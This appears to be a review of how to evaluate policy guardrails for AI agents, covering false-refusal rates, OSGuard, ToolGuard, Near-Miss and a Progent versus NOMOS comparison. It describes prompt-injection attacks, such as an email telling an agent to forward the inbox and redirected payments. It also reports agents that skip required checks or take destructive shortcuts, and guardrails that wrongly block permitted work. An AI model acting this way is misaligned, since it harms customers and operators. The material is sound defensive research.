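| | Balanced test | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 100 |
| Violations caught | 4,700 | 94 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 6 |
| Permitted actions wrongly blocked | 400 | 792 |
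| Share of blocks that are right | 92% | 11% |

The guardrail is equally good in both columns. In ordinary work, though, a person who reviewed its blocks would have to read 886 cases to find 94 violations. If p is the share of actions that are violations, r the share of violations caught and f the share of permitted actions refused, then

share of blocks that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

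For half the blocks to be right when p is 1%, f would have to fall from 8% to about 0.95%.

The value of p also depends on the agent. In Yu and colleagues' unguarded airline runs, 66.3% of state-changing calls broke a rule, and at that rate about 96% of this guardrail's blocks would be correct. If the airline switched to a model that broke rules less often, a larger share of the blocks would be mistakes, even though the guardrail hadn't changed.

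Small error rates also add up over a task. If a guardrail wrongly refuses 8% of permitted changes and its mistakes are independent, a customer whose request takes five permitted changes has a 34% chance (1 − 0.92⁵) of at least one false refusal. Mistakes by fixed rules aren't independent, because a faulty rule refuses the same kind of request every time. It may block every customer who wants a particular cabin upgrade without affecting most others.

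Whether 792 false refusals are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. A false refusal does little harm if the agent only has to ask the customer to confirm, but few businesses would accept one that ends the conversation. Verdicts on recorded actions can't show which will happen.

### OSGuard: from single decisions to complete tasks

After a guardrail refuses an action, an agent may correct itself, find another route to the same violation, or give up. Testers have to run the agent with the guardrail on to see which it does. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate desktop computers, both on single actions and on complete tasks.

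The single-action test has 324 examples. Each contains the user's request, the current screen and the action the agent proposes. People labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the request, or unsafe, using only the information the guardrail would receive. An unsafe action has a serious side effect that the task doesn't require, such as exposing private data. Some actions come from real runs. For others, the researchers asked a model to propose a different task from the same screen, sometimes one with a hidden danger.

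The best guardrail, Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a prompt, labeled 79.9% of actions correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT 5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This score understates how well Gemini blocks actions because it counts confusing unrelated actions with unsafe ones as an error, even though the guardrail stops both. Gemini's precision and F1 score on allowed actions imply that it let through about 24 of the 244 actions it should have stopped and blocked about 3 of the 80 it should have allowed.

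The examples vary greatly in difficulty. Gemini was right about all 49 actions from standard tasks, but people had labelled all of them as allowed. On 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, it was right half the time, while a guardrail that allowed everything would have been right 53% of the time.

The complete tasks contain hazards of this harder kind. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete and made 45 variants by changing the computer's contents but not the request. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from the browser, and the researchers add other sites to the history. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take a shortcut and delete everything. Software checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it preserved what it should have.

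| Outcome | No guardrail | Gemini guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated refusals | not applicable | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail changed the outcome of only three tasks. It led the agent to a safe solution in one, stopped an unsafe run in another, and in the third stopped a run that had been safe without it. A guardrail that blocks 90% of bad actions in a mixed test set can therefore be nearly useless against the hazards an operator cares about. The figures appear to come from one run per task, so a change this small could be due to chance.

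### What repeated runs reveal

Running each task several times shows whether a guardrail makes an agent dependable or only changes which attempts succeed. ToolGuard's results on the airline tasks show why a report should give both Pass^1 and Pass^4. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT 5.4. Each cell gives the percentage without ToolGuard, then the percentage with it.

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks to refuse | 26 tasks to carry out |
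|---|---|---|---|
| Pass^1 | 64.0 → 57.5 | 86.5 → 96.9 | 43.3 → 21.2 |
| Pass^4 | 46.0 → 52.0 | 75.0 → 87.5 | 19.2 → 19.2 |

ToolGuard raises the agent's overall Pass^4 score and doesn't lower its score on legitimate changes, but it reduces the overall Pass^1 score and halves the score on those changes. Both results are correct, because Pass^4 counts only tasks that the agent completes in every attempt. Without ToolGuard, the agent made the right change in 45 of 104 attempts, and 20 of those successes came from five tasks that it completed every time. With ToolGuard, it succeeded in 22 attempts, and 20 of those again came from five tasks that it completed every time. The lost successes were almost all on tasks that the agent completed only some of the time.

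It is just as important to separate tasks the agent should refuse from tasks it should carry out. A modest-looking overall drop of 6.5 points combines a gain of about 10 points in one group with a loss of 22 in the other.

Repeating a task can't make up for having too few tasks. Yu and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about ±5 points for Pass^1 and ±10 for Pass^5 when comparing sets of rules on the 50 airline tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce the effect of the model's randomness but wouldn't show how the guardrail handles requests the benchmark leaves out.

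### Measuring delay and cost in complete runs

The time a guardrail takes to decide is only part of the delay it causes. NOMOS decides almost instantly, yet in Yu and colleagues' tests, adding it raised the average airline run from 20.1 seconds to 21.3. The agent probably needed the extra second to respond to refusals. Testers should therefore time complete runs.

The slowest runs matter too, because a few customers can wait a long time even when the average wait is short. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a model-based verifier, which took 1.7 times as long on average and 2.8 times as long at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of runs finish.

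The total cost of a guardrail includes preparation. Compiling the airline rules took 40 model calls, which cost nothing extra on the company's own machines and $1.02 with a commercial model. Those figures exclude the labor of preparing the predicates, which is probably the largest cost. A model-based guardrail may need less preparation but costs money for every action it checks, so the cheaper choice depends on how many customers the agent serves.

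### A violation count based on the guardrail's own rules

A paper can follow all these steps and still report a misleading number. Hong and colleagues wrote checks by hand for 23 of the 88 clauses in their medical policy and counted violations of only those 23, and the violation rate fell to zero. As Mondl and colleagues point out, this result holds "by construction", and it doesn't show whether the agent followed the other 65 clauses.

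The remedy is to have someone write a separate checker from the policy text. That checker can also have gaps, as Yu and colleagues found when they audited theirs. A violation rate is much easier to interpret if the paper also states how many of the policy's clauses the checker covers.

### Near-Miss: right results without the required checks

The airline policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. Suppose a customer truthfully says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. The run passes because the database ends in the correct state, but the agent would have done the same for a customer who was lying. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get the right result without checking that the policy allows the action.

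Researchers replayed recorded runs and executed ToolGuard's code for each state-changing call. Whenever that code needed to look something up, other software checked whether the agent had already made the same lookup, or a different one that returned the same fact, earlier in the run. If the agent had done neither and the run still ended in the correct state, the researchers counted a near miss.

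The researchers tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent made a state-changing call. GPT-5-chat had the lowest rate of detected violations (12.0% of all its runs) but the highest rate of near misses (17.3% of its runs with a state-changing call). A low violation rate may therefore be partly due to customers who happen to tell the truth.

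Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a customer to it. They also tended to charge the card from the original booking without confirming that it was still in the customer's profile. Rabinovich and colleagues had added a dedicated flight-status tool to the benchmark, so the rate of skipped checks might differ with the original tools.

The measured rate of near misses depends on the code that searches the runs. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of the cases it reported were false alarms, which would have raised the measured rate to between 17% and 20%. If ToolGuard's code leaves out a clause, neither version can detect a skipped check for that clause.

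A stricter standard finds more faults, but not all of them are serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that received a full score although the agent never confirmed that its cancellation had gone through. The paper's tool, AgentPex, had included this step in its predicted plan. Skipping it is risky if a booking system can fail silently, but less serious than skipping a check that the policy requires. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the required telecom steps themselves, and found that 56.2% of PolicyGuide's runs reached the right result by those steps.

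### Six chosen tasks or the whole benchmark

Yu and colleagues cite a test of FORGE on six selected airline and retail tasks, in which the share of successful runs rose from 58% to 98%. Palumbo and colleagues found an average gain in Pass^4 of about 9 points over all 50 airline tasks and less than 3 points over all 114 retail tasks.

The numbers aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, and the larger gain may be real for those six tasks. Testing only tasks where the policy is likely to matter can show that a guardrail works as intended, but not how much an airline would gain over all its customers' requests, most of which may never come close to breaking a rule. The six-task test had 90 runs in each condition, but they were repeats of the same few situations.

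### Progent: permissions for one task at a time

All these problems of interpretation come up when two guardrails get their rules from different places. NOMOS compiles an organization's written policy once and applies it to every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes new permissions for each task, based on the user's request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent's first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a second policy that also allows reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, a third policy limits posts to that name. If one of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address,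 the agent may try to obey. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email, and tells the agent to continue with the original task.

An attacker could also try to trick the model that writes the policies. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

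A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, checks this for every possible set of arguments. Any policy that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or from a setting that the operator has chosen. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests needed approval.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are therefore evidence that the model writes good policies, but not that the solver's check stops attacks. With policy updates switched off, the first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

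Progent assumes the user is honest. If an airline customer asked for a forbidden flight change, a policy based on that request would allow it. The airline could add fixed rules that apply to every task, but people have to write them by hand.

### Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks

Yu and colleagues ran Progent and NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same agent, attacks and scoring. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's policies.

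| | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The source of each policy explains much of the difference. One user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and another asks it to pay the bill in a file. Neither request includes the recipient's account number, so Progent's policy, which is based on the request, can't limit payments to the right account and allows payments to the attacker's account. These two tasks produced three quarters of the successful attacks against Progent. NOMOS's rule comes from a written bank policy that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before, so it blocks payments to the attacker's account however the user words the request.

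The same rule also makes NOMOS block the legitimate payment in the task with the bill in a file, because the correct account number appears only in that file too. NOMOS still allows payments that the agent diverts to someone the customer has paid before. These diverted payments don't count toward the attack success rate, because the money doesn't reach the attacker.

This ranking is provisional, because NOMOS's developers ran the comparison and used only 16 user tasks. NOMOS's lead under attack is statistically significant, but the difference between the two systems in tasks completed without an attack is not. Yu and colleagues also wrote the bank's policy and revised it after a confirmation clause interfered with harmless runs of these same tasks, which probably helped NOMOS's completion rate. They could reproduce only the automatic version of Progent, without hand-written rules. Progent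 might also do better with a stronger model writing its policies, since Shi and colleagues found that the rate of successful attacks against it depended on that model.

The result is most useful for choosing between the two approaches. Permissions for a single task can be very narrow when the request names everything the agent needs, but a standing rule about who may receive money protects the customer better when the agent has to find the recipient itself.

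### A checklist for a new paper's claims

- Who labelled the violations, and had they seen the guardrail's rules?
- How many of the policy's clauses does the violation count cover?
- Does the paper report missed violations and false refusals separately?
- What share of the test actions were violations, and how many blocks would be right at the rate expected in use?
- Did the agent run live, and are there separate results for tasks it should refuse and tasks it should carry out?
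- Does the score cover the required steps or only the final state?
- How many different tasks were there, who chose them, and did the developers use them while building the guardrail?
- How many times did the agent attempt each task, and could chance explain the difference?
- Did the competing system get the same model, policy and information?
- How much time and money did the guardrail add per task, and how many hours did people spend preparing it?
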